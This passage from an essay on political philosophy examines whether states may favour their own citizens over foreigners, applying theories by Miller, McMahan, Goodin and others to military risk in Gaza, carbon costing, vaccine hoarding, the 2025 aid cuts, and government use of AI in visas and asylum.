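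Miller bases a similar order on human rights, which he thinks a state may not violate even for its own people's benefit. For example, he would not switch a runaway trolley from a track where it will hit a compatriot to one where it will hit a foreigner. In *And Who is My Neighbour?*, he adds that our main duty to all human beings is not to harm them. His broad notion of harm includes exploiting people, taking their natural resources and destroying the environment they depend on for their living.

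Goodin contrasts only helping with harming, so his account has two steps, while McMahan's has three. Goodin's assigned responsibility model explains why, between states, harming foreigners is more serious than failing to help them. A state that injures another state's citizens also wrongs the state responsible for them, and that state may demand redress.

McMahan's parent kills a child to use his organs, whereas much of the harm that states do to foreigners is a side effect. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* (Davis 2021) describes a case from Hurka that involves this second kind of harm. A rescuer can stop an attacker only with a grenade that will also kill an innocent bystander. Hurka thinks a stranger may not throw it but the victim's father may, even if it will kill more than one bystander. He concludes that a nation at war may give its own civilians' lives some preference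 over the lives of enemy civilians whom it kills unintentionally. Miller's trolley also kills as a side effect, but Miller allows compatriots no preference. So people who accept the same order can still disagree about much of what armies and factories may do.

### Soldiers and foreign civilians

According to the traditional doctrine of double effect, an army may attack a military target even if it knows that civilians will die, provided it does not intend their deaths and the deaths are not out of proportion to the target's military value. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that these conditions are too weak, and that attackers must also try to avoid killing civilians and accept some risk or loss to themselves in doing so.

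How much risk soldiers should take to protect foreign civilians became a public dispute after Israel's war in Gaza in the winter of 2008–09. Asa Kasher, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University, and Amos Yadlin, then Israel's chief of military intelligence, had written an ethical doctrine for fighting terrorists. Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit criticized it for putting the safety of Israeli soldiers ahead of that of foreign civilians. They imagined that Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, had captured Manara, a kibbutz in northern Israel. In their view, soldiers retaking it should be equally careful of innocent people there whether they were Israelis or foreigners. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* calls this view the “as-if” thesis, which holds that a commander should decide how many civilian deaths an attack may cause as if the civilians were citizens of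 his own state.

Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books in June 2009 that their critics had misread them. They hold that a state is responsible for everyone in territory under its effective control, citizen or not, and must use police methods there that allow no collateral deaths. Elsewhere, its army must still try to spare civilians but need not endanger its soldiers to do so. They point out that Israel made more than 150,000 warning phone calls in Gaza. A conscript, they argue, is a citizen in uniform, and the state owes him a justification for every risk it makes him take. They think defending his fellow citizens justifies such risks, but sparing the neighbors of terrorists does not once the army has made effective efforts to warn them.

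Their distinction depends on who controls a place, so it is closer to Blake's view of the state than to Miller's. A Lebanese visitor in an Israeli town would receive the same protection as the Israelis around her.

Margalit and Walzer answered that an attacking army never has effective control of the place it is attacking, since otherwise it would not need to attack. In their example, Hezbollah controls Manara, even though it is in Israel. If Israeli soldiers must take risks for the civilians there, they must take them on other battlefields too. Margalit and Walzer also doubted that warnings are enough. When American forces in Vietnam told civilians to leave an area, some always stayed because they were old or sick, were caring for someone who was, feared looters, or had nowhere to go. An army that wants to spare such people has to find out whether they are still there, which is usually dangerous.

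In a letter, the historian Zeev Sternhell described how two tank shells killed three daughters and a niece of a Gazan doctor in the family's home in January 2009. Israel's defense ministry said the doctor was to blame because he had ignored warnings to leave. Sternhell asked where the family should have gone, since soldiers assumed that anyone moving in the streets was an enemy.

Avineri took Israel's side on the principle. He thought it preposterous to ask an army to take as much care of enemy civilians as of the people it is defending, and said that no elected leader would promise to do so. Margalit and Walzer replied that they were not asking for that. They held that the United States should provide health care for Americans but need not do so for Afghans. Israel must protect its own civilians against attack from any source, and may risk soldiers' lives to rescue them, as it did when it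 freed hostages at Entebbe, Uganda, in 1976. It need not do the same for other countries' citizens. In their view, nationality becomes irrelevant only when Israel's own attack endangers people.

This reply follows McMahan's order closely, and it makes the "as-if" thesis less extreme than it sounds. The thesis requires a commander to weigh risks to soldiers against harm to civilians in the same way whether the civilians are Israeli or Lebanese, but it does not specify how much risk soldiers must take. If he would not risk ten soldiers to spare one Israeli bystander, he need not risk them to spare a Lebanese one.

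### How much risk?

The argument resumed seven years later, with Walzer now saying that soldiers should accept "some risk" to reduce civilian deaths, as long as they do not endanger the mission. Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, objected that this gives a commander almost no guidance, because one brigade might take moderate risks and another hardly any, depending on their officers' personal values. They also thought Walzer's condition undermined his rule, because soldiers who first try to separate terrorists from their neighbors usually give away their position and lose surprise, which endangers the mission.

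They denied wanting to spare soldiers all risk, since fighting on the ground is always dangerous. In their view, the mission justifies some risks, but any further risk for the sake of the terrorists' neighbors is excessive. They asked why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a neighbor who has heard the warnings and chosen to stay. They put most of the blame for civilian deaths on terrorists who hide among civilians to deter attacks.

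Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, pointed out that Kasher and Yadlin also accept the rule of proportionality. That rule will sometimes forbid the attack that is safest for soldiers, such as shelling a crowded building from a distance, and soldiers must then use a more dangerous one. So Kasher and Yadlin must either accept some additional risk to soldiers or give up proportionality as a real limit. Walzer admitted that he could not say exactly how much risk is enough, and thought it would be presumptuous for a professor in his office to try. He held that terrorists who hide among civilians bear the primary responsibility, but not all of it.

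Walzer's argument is the stronger one here. Suppose gunmen are firing from a house where a family is sheltering. The army can shell the house and kill the family, or send in a squad and perhaps lose a soldier. The gunmen would be the ones who killed the soldier, whereas the army would have killed the family, even though the gunmen share the blame. The state has a duty to protect its soldier from harm, but its duty not to kill the family is normally stronger. Kasher and Yadlin are right, though, that an officer can defeat Walzer's rule by treating every lost advantage as a danger to the mission, and he can do this even if he agrees with the principle.

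Proportionality also leaves room for judgment, within limits. Discussing the more recent war in Gaza, Walzer told Haaretz (2026) that a Hamas observation post on a roof did not justify destroying the 40 apartments below it.

Miller's theory supports Margalit and Walzer, since he allows no partiality in the duty not to violate rights. McMahan's leaves a little room to prefer compatriots when the harm is a side effect, but less than a parent would have to prefer their own child. Goodin's counts against Kasher and Yadlin's claim that Israel has less responsibility for people in Gaza because it does not control the territory. If the authorities who do control it fight from among their own people, those people have no competent protector, and on Goodin's view that gives them a stronger claim on everyone else, including Israel.

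### Can the duty to protect justify killing?

The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks the duty to protect one's own can sometimes outweigh the duty not to kill, though the duty not to kill has so far seemed much stronger. He starts from the difficulty of reconciling justified war with the right to life. One solution is that the people soldiers kill are "liable", meaning they have lost their right not to be killed, as an attacker does when he threatens an innocent person. But McMahan notes in his *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”* that wars almost inevitably kill civilians, few if any of whom are liable, and that the problem is more extensive than it may seem.

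In *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (2013), Lazar argues that part of the answer lies in the duties people owe to those they love. An invasion may threaten a soldier's children with death or injury, and his duty to protect them can override the right to life of some of the people he must kill to win.

One objection is that this would also allow McMahan's parent to kill a child for his organs. Lazar answers in *A Reply to McMahan* that killing a combatant who is not liable to be killed is among the less wrongful kinds of wrongful killing, while killing a noncombatant who is not liable is among the more wrongful. Duties to loved ones may therefore be strong enough to justify killing the combatant but not the noncombatant.

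This argument justifies less than a state might want. The duties are owed to particular loved ones, and a soldier from Haifa may have no loved ones in Tel Aviv. Perhaps an army can act on all its soldiers' duties together, since none of them could protect his family alone. But enemy soldiers have families too, and Lazar accepts that such duties can justify killing even combatants who fight on the just side of a war. A conscript in an invading army might therefore be justified in killing the people resisting it, which many readers will find hard to accept. The argument also gives Kasher and Yadlin little support, because the family in the house are noncombatants. Lazar says that it does not license killing noncombatants intentionally, and deaths that an army foresees but does not intend need a separate argument.

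Davis defends a role for nationality itself. Some philosophers reject Hurka's comparison between a father and a nation because it seems wrong to throw the grenade merely to save a compatriot. David Lefkowitz and Cécile Fabre argue that if nationality does not justify killing a bystander in an ordinary case, it does not justify it in war. Davis replies that this does not follow, because compatriots, like colleagues, have reasons to favor one another only in certain contexts.

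Davis imagines a plane crash on a remote island, with survivors from many countries. Two Canadians among them have no special reason to share scarce supplies with each other. If a Canadian fishing boat arrives with room for only some of the survivors, its crew should choose by need. But a Canadian naval ship may take the Canadians first, because the navy is an institution through which Canadians look after one another. If terrorists attack a resort because its guests are Canadian, the guests also gain a special reason to help one another, which an ordinary robbery would not give them. Davis thinks war clearly gives compatriots such reasons, since it threatens the institutions they share and often makes people targets because of their nationality.

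This explains well why a national health service may treat citizens first, even if a citizen who meets two sick strangers on holiday should not choose between them by nationality. It does not show that compatriots may kill for one another, because the naval ship only chooses whom to rescue. Davis acknowledges that his argument shows only that nationality matters in war, not that it matters enough to outweigh serious duties to outsiders.

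There is also reason to doubt that the right context can make so much difference. Davis considers an attacker who is about to remove a life-saving medical device from a man named Bob. You can stop the attacker only with a grenade that will also kill two foreigners. If Bob bought the device himself, Davis thinks you may not throw it. If a public health service supplied the device, his view seems to imply that you may, though he says his argument about war does not depend on this case. It is hard to believe that two people's right to life depends on who paid for Bob's device. Or suppose a city owns the trolley in Miller's example and a public employee is at the switch. She works for a shared institution, but she still may not send the trolley toward a foreigner to save a citizen.

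### What a ton of carbon costs, and to whom

The same question arises with pollution, which harms foreigners who are not enemies. When an American agency proposes a major regulation, it normally estimates the costs and benefits in dollars. For rules that reduce carbon dioxide, agencies have often used the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage from emitting one more metric ton, including heat deaths, failed crops and flooded houses. Carbon dioxide emitted in Ohio mixes into the whole atmosphere, so most of this damage happens outside the United States.

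Federal agencies counted climate damage worldwide under President Obama, but under President Trump's first administration they based their main estimates on damage within the United States. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office compared the two methods using the same 3 percent discount rate (the yearly rate at which economists mark down future losses). It reported that a ton of carbon dioxide emitted that year would cause about $50 of damage worldwide and about $7 of domestic damage. Trump's officials also used a 7 percent rate, which reduced the domestic figure to about $1.

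Suppose a rule would cost $25 for each ton it prevents. It easily passes if the agency counts damage to everyone and fails if the agency counts only damage to Americans. The domestic method goes well beyond giving compatriots extra weight, because it gives the other $43 of damage no weight. If the agency instead gave Americans double weight by counting foreign damage at half its value, the damage from a ton would come to $7 + $21.50 = $28.50, and the rule would still pass.

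President Biden's administration returned to counting worldwide damage, first with an interim figure of $51 and then, in 2023, with an Environmental Protection Agency estimate of $190 for a ton emitted in 2020. Much of that increase came from newer science and a lower discount rate of 2 percent. In January 2025, President Trump withdrew the government-wide estimates. That May, the White House told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas damage unless a statute plainly required it. In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency also repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the basis for its emission limits for cars. The choice in 2026 is no longer mainly between $7 and a much higher worldwide figure, because agencies assign no dollar value to climate damage in most rules. This practice can't be partiality toward Americans,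 since it also leaves out the damage to them.

The domestic method is backed by a respectable argument that Americans pay for the rules and their government answers to them. Under White House guidance from 2003, agencies are supposed to focus on effects on U.S. citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. But even a government that cared only about its own people might have reason to count worldwide damage. If seven similar countries each suffer about $7 of the $50 and count only their own losses, all of them will reject a measure that costs $25 a ton. If all seven adopted it and each cut one ton, each would pay $25 and avoid about $49 of damage. Whether one country should act first depends partly on whether the others are likely to follow.

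Goodin's division of labor fits this case poorly. Dividing patients among doctors works because one doctor's care for her patients does not usually make another's patients ill. But states share an atmosphere, so they can all end up worse off even if each looks after its own citizens conscientiously. Goodin would therefore have to treat the duty not to damage other people's climate as one that states can't divide up by citizenship.

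Miller counts destroying the environment people depend on as a violation of what we owe to everyone, so he can't ignore a Bangladeshi farmer whose land disappears under the sea. He might give less weight to a Swiss ski resort's lost profits, which don't threaten anyone's basic rights. If emitting carbon counts as causing harm, McMahan's order also requires giving some weight to damage abroad.

On that assumption, even the worldwide figure may be too permissive, because it allows Americans to emit a ton whenever doing so is worth more than $50 to them, even though foreigners bear most of the damage without compensation. We would not let a factory owner poison his neighbor's well just because his profits exceeded the neighbor's medical bills.

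But it is disputed whether the American government harms foreigners when it declines to regulate. Agencies count the damage a rule prevents as a benefit, which makes cutting emissions look like a gift to the rest of the world, which states have wide discretion to withhold. If the baseline is instead a world without the emissions, the same damage looks like an injury. Most of the emissions also come from private companies and drivers, so on Miller's theory, restraining them might fall under the duty to prevent others from violating rights, in which he allows some partiality. The International Court of Justice took a stricter view in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, concluding that a state can breach its own duty by failing to regulate private emitters.

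Even then, no single ton of emissions floods a particular farm. Someone may think that a state permitting nearly five billion tons a year harms a great many people, even though a driver in Ohio harms nobody. That person can accept McMahan's ordering and still be unsure at what point failing to help becomes causing harm.

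## How do the accounts judge scarce vaccines and cuts to foreign aid?

It is also hard to tell whether a government is causing harm or failing to help when it buys up medicine that other countries need, or stops paying for medicine that people abroad already take. Rich countries bought up vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2025 several of them made deep cuts to programs that kept people alive in poorer countries.

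### Buying vaccines in advance

In 2020, rich governments began signing contracts for COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew which ones would work. *Crisis Nationalism* (Beaton, Gadomski and colleagues, 2021) cites a coalition of charities that calculated that by December, countries with 14 percent of the world's population had secured 53 percent of the most promising vaccines. The charities expected nine out of ten people in 70 poorer countries to go unvaccinated in 2021. Canada had ordered enough to vaccinate each of its citizens five times. *Global Interdependence, Just Vaccine Allocation, and Compensatory Justice* (Fredette, 2025) reports that the United States bought 1.2 billion doses from outside suppliers in addition to those it produced domestically, while Moldova and Albania had bought enough for 5 percent of their people.

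Canada ordered about ten vaccine doses per person, spreading its orders over several companies because some of the vaccines might have failed. Many of its contracts were options to buy. The risk of failure explains why Canada signed so many contracts, but it doesn't justify holding on to surplus doses once several vaccines had worked. Around 190 countries also joined COVAX, a scheme to buy and share vaccines through the World Health Organization and its partners. COVAX was short of money for long periods while its richer members kept making their own deals.

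Two teams later used models to estimate how many deaths a more equal supply of vaccines would have prevented. A team at Imperial College London calculated in 2022 that nearly 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had vaccinated 40 percent of its population by the end of 2021, the World Health Organization's target. A team at the University of Warwick estimated that sharing doses by need would have saved 1.3 million lives by then, and as many as 3.8 million if rich countries had also kept more of their restrictions in place. Poor countries also faced obstacles besides supply. Some received doses too close to their expiry dates to use, and others lacked the staff and refrigerators to deliver them quickly.

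### Does any account permit hoarding?

In ordinary times, a rich state that favors its citizens usually puts their lesser needs ahead of foreigners' greater ones. In a pandemic, a 75-year-old in Toronto and one in Harare may need the same dose to stay alive, and one might expect shared citizenship to matter more when needs are equal. Beaton and colleagues call favoring citizens in such an emergency "crisis nationalism". They assess instrumental, institutional and relational defenses of it, which roughly match the views of Goodin, Blake and Miller.

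The instrumental defense permits a government to put its own people first only if doing so helps meet everyone's needs. Beaton and colleagues think it could allow a country with many elderly people or weak hospitals to keep extra doses as part of a plan to reduce deaths worldwide, but could not allow a low-risk rich country to do so. They say experts generally agreed that distributing vaccines by need would end the pandemic fastest. Goodin's division of labor still explains why each health ministry should run its own vaccination clinics. But ministries that bid against one another for a fixed supply are no longer dividing up a common task, because one can gain doses only if another loses them.

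The institutional defense mainly supports equality among citizens, and its defenders, like Blake, also accept a duty to meet everyone's basic needs. Beaton and colleagues add that two people can't escape their duties to a third person by setting up a scheme together, and that a scheme may not take more than its fair share to distribute among its members.

When basic needs are at stake on both sides, though, Beaton and colleagues reply that it matters how a country became able to buy the vaccines. If Canada could outbid Zimbabwe because of unfair economic and political advantages, it can't simply cite its duties to Canadians as a reason to keep what it bought. This reply may be too broad, since it would apply equally to every scanner and schoolbook Canada buys with the same wealth. It also depends on how much of that wealth comes from injustice, which is very hard to establish.

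Miller had already discussed a case like this in 2007, in *National Responsibility and Global Justice*. He imagined a government with only enough flu vaccine for some vulnerable people, and thought it could treat all its vulnerable citizens before sending any surplus abroad, even if some foreigners were more vulnerable and would get nothing from their own health services. This is the most permissive version of the relational defense, but it permits much less than many governments did. Miller doesn't say that a government may vaccinate healthy 25-year-olds before sending anything to nurses and old people elsewhere.

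Beaton and colleagues add that, according to Miller, a state that can't meet foreigners' basic needs because of scarcity must work to end the scarcity, for example by suspending patents or paying for factories. They also argue that a rich state that buys more doses than it needs deprives other people of a basic good, rather than merely failing to help them. If they are right, Miller's own view forbids hoarding, because it allows no partiality in the duty not to violate rights.

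A country that buys a vaccine dose is less likely to deprive someone else of it if the money helps increase supply. Early contracts helped companies build factories before they had a product to sell, so some doses that rich countries bought would not otherwise have existed. A bulk order in 2021, when factories were already at full capacity, was more likely to delay another buyer's doses. Export restrictions, which both the United States and India imposed for a time, more clearly blocked access because they stopped willing sellers from supplying willing buyers.

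Beaton and colleagues allow a government some discretion to put its own people first in a pandemic, as long as it sincerely weighs foreigners' claims and does something to offset the harm of favoring its own. Sincerity alone would not help the woman in Harare, so any help for her would have to come mostly from the offsetting measures. Beaton and colleagues don't say how much offsetting is enough.

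### A bad flu season

*On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021) sets a more exact limit. Under its "fair priority for residents" framework, a government may keep doses for its residents as long as it needs them to bring deaths down to the level of a bad influenza season. After that, it must share. Kok-Chor Tan co-wrote both this paper and *Crisis Nationalism*.

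The threshold is based on the deaths a society already tolerates. About 60,000 Americans died of flu in the harsh 2017–18 season, or 165 a day averaged over the year. That was about 2 percent of all deaths, and the government did not close schools or restrict travel. Emanuel and colleagues infer that a similar number of deaths from COVID-19 would not be an emergency. If only an emergency justifies closing schools, they argue, only an emergency justifies keeping vaccine from people who are dying elsewhere. The figure is approximate, and in the Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part Two, with Ezekiel J. Emanuel* (2021), Emanuel put it at 100 to 150 deaths a day.

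The count includes indirect deaths, such as those of heart patients who can't get a bed because COVID-19 patients have filled the hospital. A government must also keep reasonable precautions, such as masks and better ventilation. It may not use doses just to let its people stop wearing masks while people abroad are dying in large numbers. But it need not keep its schools shut to free up vaccine, and a country that has held deaths down only through lockdowns may vaccinate enough people to end the lockdowns safely.

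Emanuel and colleagues focus on deaths because nobody can compensate the dead, and because governments can count deaths more easily than other harms during a crisis. *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?* points to the unemployment, hunger and lost schooling that restrictions caused, and questions whether the morality of vaccine nationalism has a clear yes-or-no answer. Emanuel and colleagues reply that bringing deaths under control also lets most schools and businesses reopen, and that some people's interest in a full return to normal life can't outweigh others' interest in surviving.

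They also reject the argument that countries whose taxpayers funded the research should keep the results. Hospitals don't give scarce livers to the patients who can pay most, or to those who have donated to liver research. Vaccine development was also more international than the argument implies. Chile, for example, supplied an extract of the quillay tree for several candidate vaccines. And countries that paid for research already benefit from being first in line. The comparison with livers is a good reply to the claim that wealth earns priority, though taxpayers who helped to create a vaccine have done more than offer money for it.

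Another objection is that well-run countries shouldn't have to give up doses for badly run ones. Emanuel and colleagues answer that withholding vaccine from people because their government mishandled the pandemic would victimize them twice. On this point they are closer to Goodin than to Miller, who thinks outsiders have a weaker duty when someone else is to blame for the need.

The framework is meant to suit people who disagree about why compatriots matter, including those who think being compatriots doesn't matter in itself. It gives priority to residents, so it would cover the Turkish welder in Germany and leave out the German who moved to Australia. Fabre, who co-wrote it, says in the Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part One, with Cécile Fabre* (2021) that a nationalism based on living under the same state is more plausible than one based on nationality.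 The framework's flu threshold depends on how much danger residents are still in, unlike the floor in the two-country example, which depended on how much foreigners lacked.

One weakness of the standard is that each country's threshold depends on its own past flu deaths. A country that has worked hard to prevent them has a lower threshold and may keep its doses longer than one that has neglected to protect its old people from flu. Emanuel and colleagues concede that governments should perhaps do more about flu, but say the standard has to be one that ordinary people can understand and officials can apply quickly. They also admit that it doesn't suit poor countries, where flu deaths often reflect a lack of money rather than a judgment about acceptable risk.

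A national death total also doesn't determine who should get the next dose. If 300 people a day are dying in a rich country, it may vaccinate its healthy students before a nurse abroad if that would help reduce the total, which Fredette finds especially troubling. But the framework allows a country to keep only the doses it needs. By late 2021, most American adults who wanted a vaccine had received one, and a large share of the dead had declined it. Keeping extra doses would not have saved them, even though deaths were far above the threshold.

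Fredette mainly objects that the framework treats rich countries as bystanders. He imagines two drowning children. The rescuer knows one of them and is partly to blame for the other being in deeper water. Fredette thinks rich countries are in a similar position because colonialism, unfair trade, greenhouse gases and the recruitment of foreign doctors have left poorer countries less able to survive a pandemic. He doubts that rich countries may put even their own health workers and most vulnerable people first, and thinks poorer countries may sometimes have to come before these groups.

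Someone who helped to cause a danger owes more than a bystander, but this argument gives different answers for different countries. Britain's history in Zimbabwe may create an obligation that Finland does not share, and an obligation arising from past harm could be met with money or debt relief instead of vaccine. Fredette accepts that the framework may work between countries with no such history, so his objection limits the framework's scope more than it refutes the framework.

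### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. By March, his administration had canceled 83 percent of the programs of USAID, the agency that delivered most American aid. In July it closed the agency and moved the remaining programs to the State Department. Other donors were also cutting aid. Britain announced in February that it would reduce its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay for defense.

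The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the official aid totals. Its *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) reports that aid from its main donors fell from $215.1 billion in 2024 to $174.3 billion in 2025. Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell 23.1 percent, the largest drop on record, and the United States accounted for three-quarters of it.

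| Donor | Aid in 2025 (billions of dollars) | Real change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 29.1 | −17.4% |
| United States | 29.0 | −56.9% |
| United Kingdom | 17.2 | −10.8% |
| Japan | 16.2 | −5.6% |
| France | 14.5 | −10.9% |
| All 34 main donors | 174.3 | −23.1% |

The OECD projects that foreign aid will fall a further 5.8 percent in 2026. Humanitarian aid fell by more than a third in 2025. The aid that governments still give doesn't simply follow need. Donor countries spent about 13 percent of it on refugees at home. Counting money from European Union institutions, much of it loans, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, while all of sub-Saharan Africa received $29.2 billion.

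### Estimating the deaths

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet*. They compared death rates in 133 countries between 2001 and 2021 with how much American aid each country received, and concluded that the aid had prevented about 91 million deaths. They projected that the cuts could lead to about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (uncertainty interval 8.5 million to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million among children under five.

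Researchers from Brazil and Spain later applied a similar method to aid from all donors. According to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*, they projected 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030 if current trends continue and 22.6 million if donors make much deeper cuts. The lower figure covers every donor but is smaller than the earlier one for the United States alone. The two studies made different assumptions about how far the cuts would go and how long they would last.

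Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, worked from budgets instead, estimating how many lives the lost funding would ordinarily have saved. They put the loss at 500,000 to 1 million lives based on what the government had paid out by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, and at 670,000 to 1.6 million based on what it had committed to pay. *The Lancet*'s figure works out at more than 2 million a year, so estimates by careful researchers differ several-fold.

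Both methods require assuming that the missing money was about as useful as the average dollar. The Center for Global Development, the think tank where Kenny and Sandefur work, says this probably makes its own estimates too pessimistic, since officials protected at least some life-saving programs. But it notes that closing USAID may have cost up to $6 billion, and that canceled awards had supported HIV treatment for an estimated 2.3 million people. Health Policy Watch's *The HIV Deaths Nobody Can Count* argues more broadly that nobody knows how many deaths follow from each dollar withdrawn, and that the wide range of HIV projections reflects researchers' assumptions more than their observations.

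Direct evidence of the cuts' effects is more limited but less speculative. *How U.S. HIV Funding Cuts Quickly Affected Care in East Africa* (Colliver, 2026) describes patient records from clinics in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. In the first five weeks after the cuts, the clinics enrolled 59 percent fewer new HIV patients than in the same period of 2024. The number of tests to check how well treatment was working fell by a third. Existing patients kept receiving care, partly because many staff worked without pay.

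The American government insists that nobody has died as a result of the cuts. Devex's *One year after US aid freeze* (2026) reports that African officials believe people have died but lack the data to say how many, partly because the cuts also disrupted clinics' record-keeping. The number is very unlikely to be zero. Someone with untreated HIV may live for years, though, which means many of the deaths would not have happened yet.

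### Is ending aid a way of doing harm?

CIDRAP's *USAID defunding could lead to 14 million deaths worldwide from infectious diseases* reports that the *Lancet* study's researchers called the crisis a "conscious and avoidable policy choice". But a government's conscious choice not to help people isn't the same as a choice to harm them.

McMahan examined similar cases in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993). In one, a Dutch boy plugs a leaking dike with his finger, gives up after many hours and goes home, and the town floods. McMahan thinks the boy lets the townspeople die, because they were safe only while he kept plugging the leak. In another, a worker seals a pipe that is leaking poison into a reservoir, then returns a year later and removes the seal. McMahan thinks the worker kills the people who drink the water, because the seal was holding without any further effort from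 him.

HIV treatment mostly resembles the boy's finger, because patients need more pills every few months and somebody has to keep buying them. A donor that stops paying is therefore withdrawing help it would have had to keep giving. But in January 2025, American officials also told clinics to stop handing out HIV drugs that were already on their shelves, before a waiver allowed much of the treatment to resume. That was closer to removing the seal. Later that year, the government destroyed about 500 tons of emergency biscuits that had expired in a Dubai warehouse. Letting food spoil after paying for it can't be partiality toward Americans, since they gained nothing from it.

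Reliance complicates the comparison with the boy. If the townspeople had seen him at the dike and sent their repair crew home, he would owe them a warning before he left, because otherwise they might be worse off than if he had never come. For two decades, African health ministries planned their budgets around American HIV money, and some would have built up their own supplies if they had expected it to stop. Cutting the money off within days, before anyone could take over, may therefore have harmed patients, even if ending it gradually would only have failed to help them.

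Miller can accept this distinction. On his view, a state that has led people to depend on it may not abandon them suddenly, but it may hand the work over after fair notice. He ranks the duty to step in below social justice at home, but not below everything else a government might want to do with the money. Britain did name another use for the money, national defense, which may be important enough to justify some cuts. But Britain would have to show that it is, and saying that the money belongs to British taxpayers isn't enough.

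Goodin's account depends less on whether withdrawal counts as harm. A lifeguard may not turn back halfway to a drowning swimmer. She may resign, but someone then has to replace her. The United States became the protector of many HIV patients through years of practice, and residual responsibility for them also falls on every other capable state. In 2025, the five largest donors all cut their aid together for the first time on record. On Goodin's view, each had less reason to leave the patients to the others, since the others were cutting aid too.

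Theories based on shared institutions are less useful for judging the withdrawal of aid. A patient who can't get her pills is absolutely deprived in Blake's sense, but under his theory she has much the same claim whether the United States has treated her for ten years or never helped her. That seems wrong, and it suggests that a state's relationship with a foreigner can create special duties even when the state doesn't govern her.

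A prerogative would excuse the cuts only if continuing the aid would have cost Americans enough. American aid fell by about $38 billion in 2025 prices, or roughly $110 per American. When American agencies judge safety rules, they typically value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, $38 billion is worth as much to Americans as preventing about 2,900 deaths among them. If the cuts caused 500,000 deaths, which is Kenny and Sandefur's lower figure, Scheffler's *M* would have to be about 170 to permit them, a weight few people would defend even for their own children. This comparison is rough, and it favors the cuts by counting all the money saved, including money that was never meant to save lives.

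### The order of love

Nine days after the aid pause began, Vice President JD Vance defended putting citizens first in a Fox News interview mainly about immigration. He described an old Christian idea that people should love their family first, then their neighbors, their community and their fellow citizens, before attending to the rest of the world. When the former British minister Rory Stewart objected, Vance told him to look up *ordo amoris*, Latin for "the order of love", and asked whether Stewart really thought he owed a stranger thousands of miles away as much as his own children.

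Pope Francis replied on February 10, 2025, in a letter to the American bishops that mainly criticized mass deportations. He wrote that Christian love is not "a concentric expansion of interests". He said people discover the true order of love by thinking about the Good Samaritan, who stops to help a wounded stranger from a hostile people after two of the man's own countrymen have walked past. Francis did not deny that states have duties to their own people, and he acknowledged a nation's right to protect its communities from violent criminals.

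Vance's position is closest to Miller's, because it treats ties as reasons in themselves and ranks duties by the closeness of those ties. But Vance's ranking alone includes none of the limits Miller draws from human rights. Vance's question to Stewart also relies on the comparison with the family that McMahan, Brighouse and Swift dispute. Stewart could agree that he owes his children far more than a stranger and still ask how much more he owes a compatriot he has never met.

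Francis's position resembles that of Barry and Tan, who hold that what we owe every human being limits what we may do for those closest to us. The parable of the Good Samaritan also fits Goodin's idea of residual responsibility, because the wounded man's own people have failed him and the duty to help falls on whoever is able.

Thinkers in the tradition Vance appealed to disagree about the reason for the order. Augustine wrote that we should love all people equally, but since we can't help everyone, we should look after those whom time, place or circumstance has brought closest to us. He compared this to drawing lots between two people with equal claims. His view is nearer to Goodin's than to Miller's, because closeness only settles who should help whom. Thomas Aquinas gave particular ties more weight in themselves, and thought we should put fellow citizens first in civic matters. But he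 also held that we should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before our own father, if our father's need is less urgent. A taxpayer needs another $110 much less urgently than an HIV patient needs her pills.

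## How do AI systems used by governments treat foreigners?

Governments now use AI in many of their dealings with foreigners, from visitor visas to espionage. The government is usually the system's principal, and the system sorts foreigners' applications or searches their messages. How the system treats them depends on what the law requires, what the developer allows, and any leanings the system picked up in training.

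### Visas, asylum and intelligence

Canada's immigration department has used machine learning since 2018 to sort visitor visa applications. Its models, which it built from past applications and officers' decisions, pick out routine cases and can find an applicant eligible without an officer's review. An officer still checks whether the applicant is a security risk. The department says the system never refuses anyone or recommends refusal, but applicants it doesn't pick out have to wait for an officer to review their eligibility.

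From 2015 to 2020, Britain's Home Office used an algorithm that rated visa applicants green, amber or red, partly by nationality, and officers looked harder at those rated red. It dropped the tool after a migrants' charity challenged it in court. The Home Office has since tested a language model that summarizes asylum interviews. In an evaluation published in 2025, it reported that the summaries saved officials 23 minutes a case. By its count, 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, which is a high error rate when an asylum claim can depend on a single date.

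Less is public about the use of AI in intelligence and diplomacy. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) mentions a State Department hub that encourages American diplomats to experiment with AI, and an Air Force platform that lets service members do the same. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas, and would revoke the visas of those it identified.

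### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies several uses of AI in migration as high-risk. They include lie detectors, tools that assess whether a traveler poses a security or health risk, systems that help officials examine visa and asylum applications, and most systems that identify people at borders. The Act exempts software that only checks whether a travel document is genuine.

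The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them, document how they work, use suitable data and make sure a person can oversee them. A public authority must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and must tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

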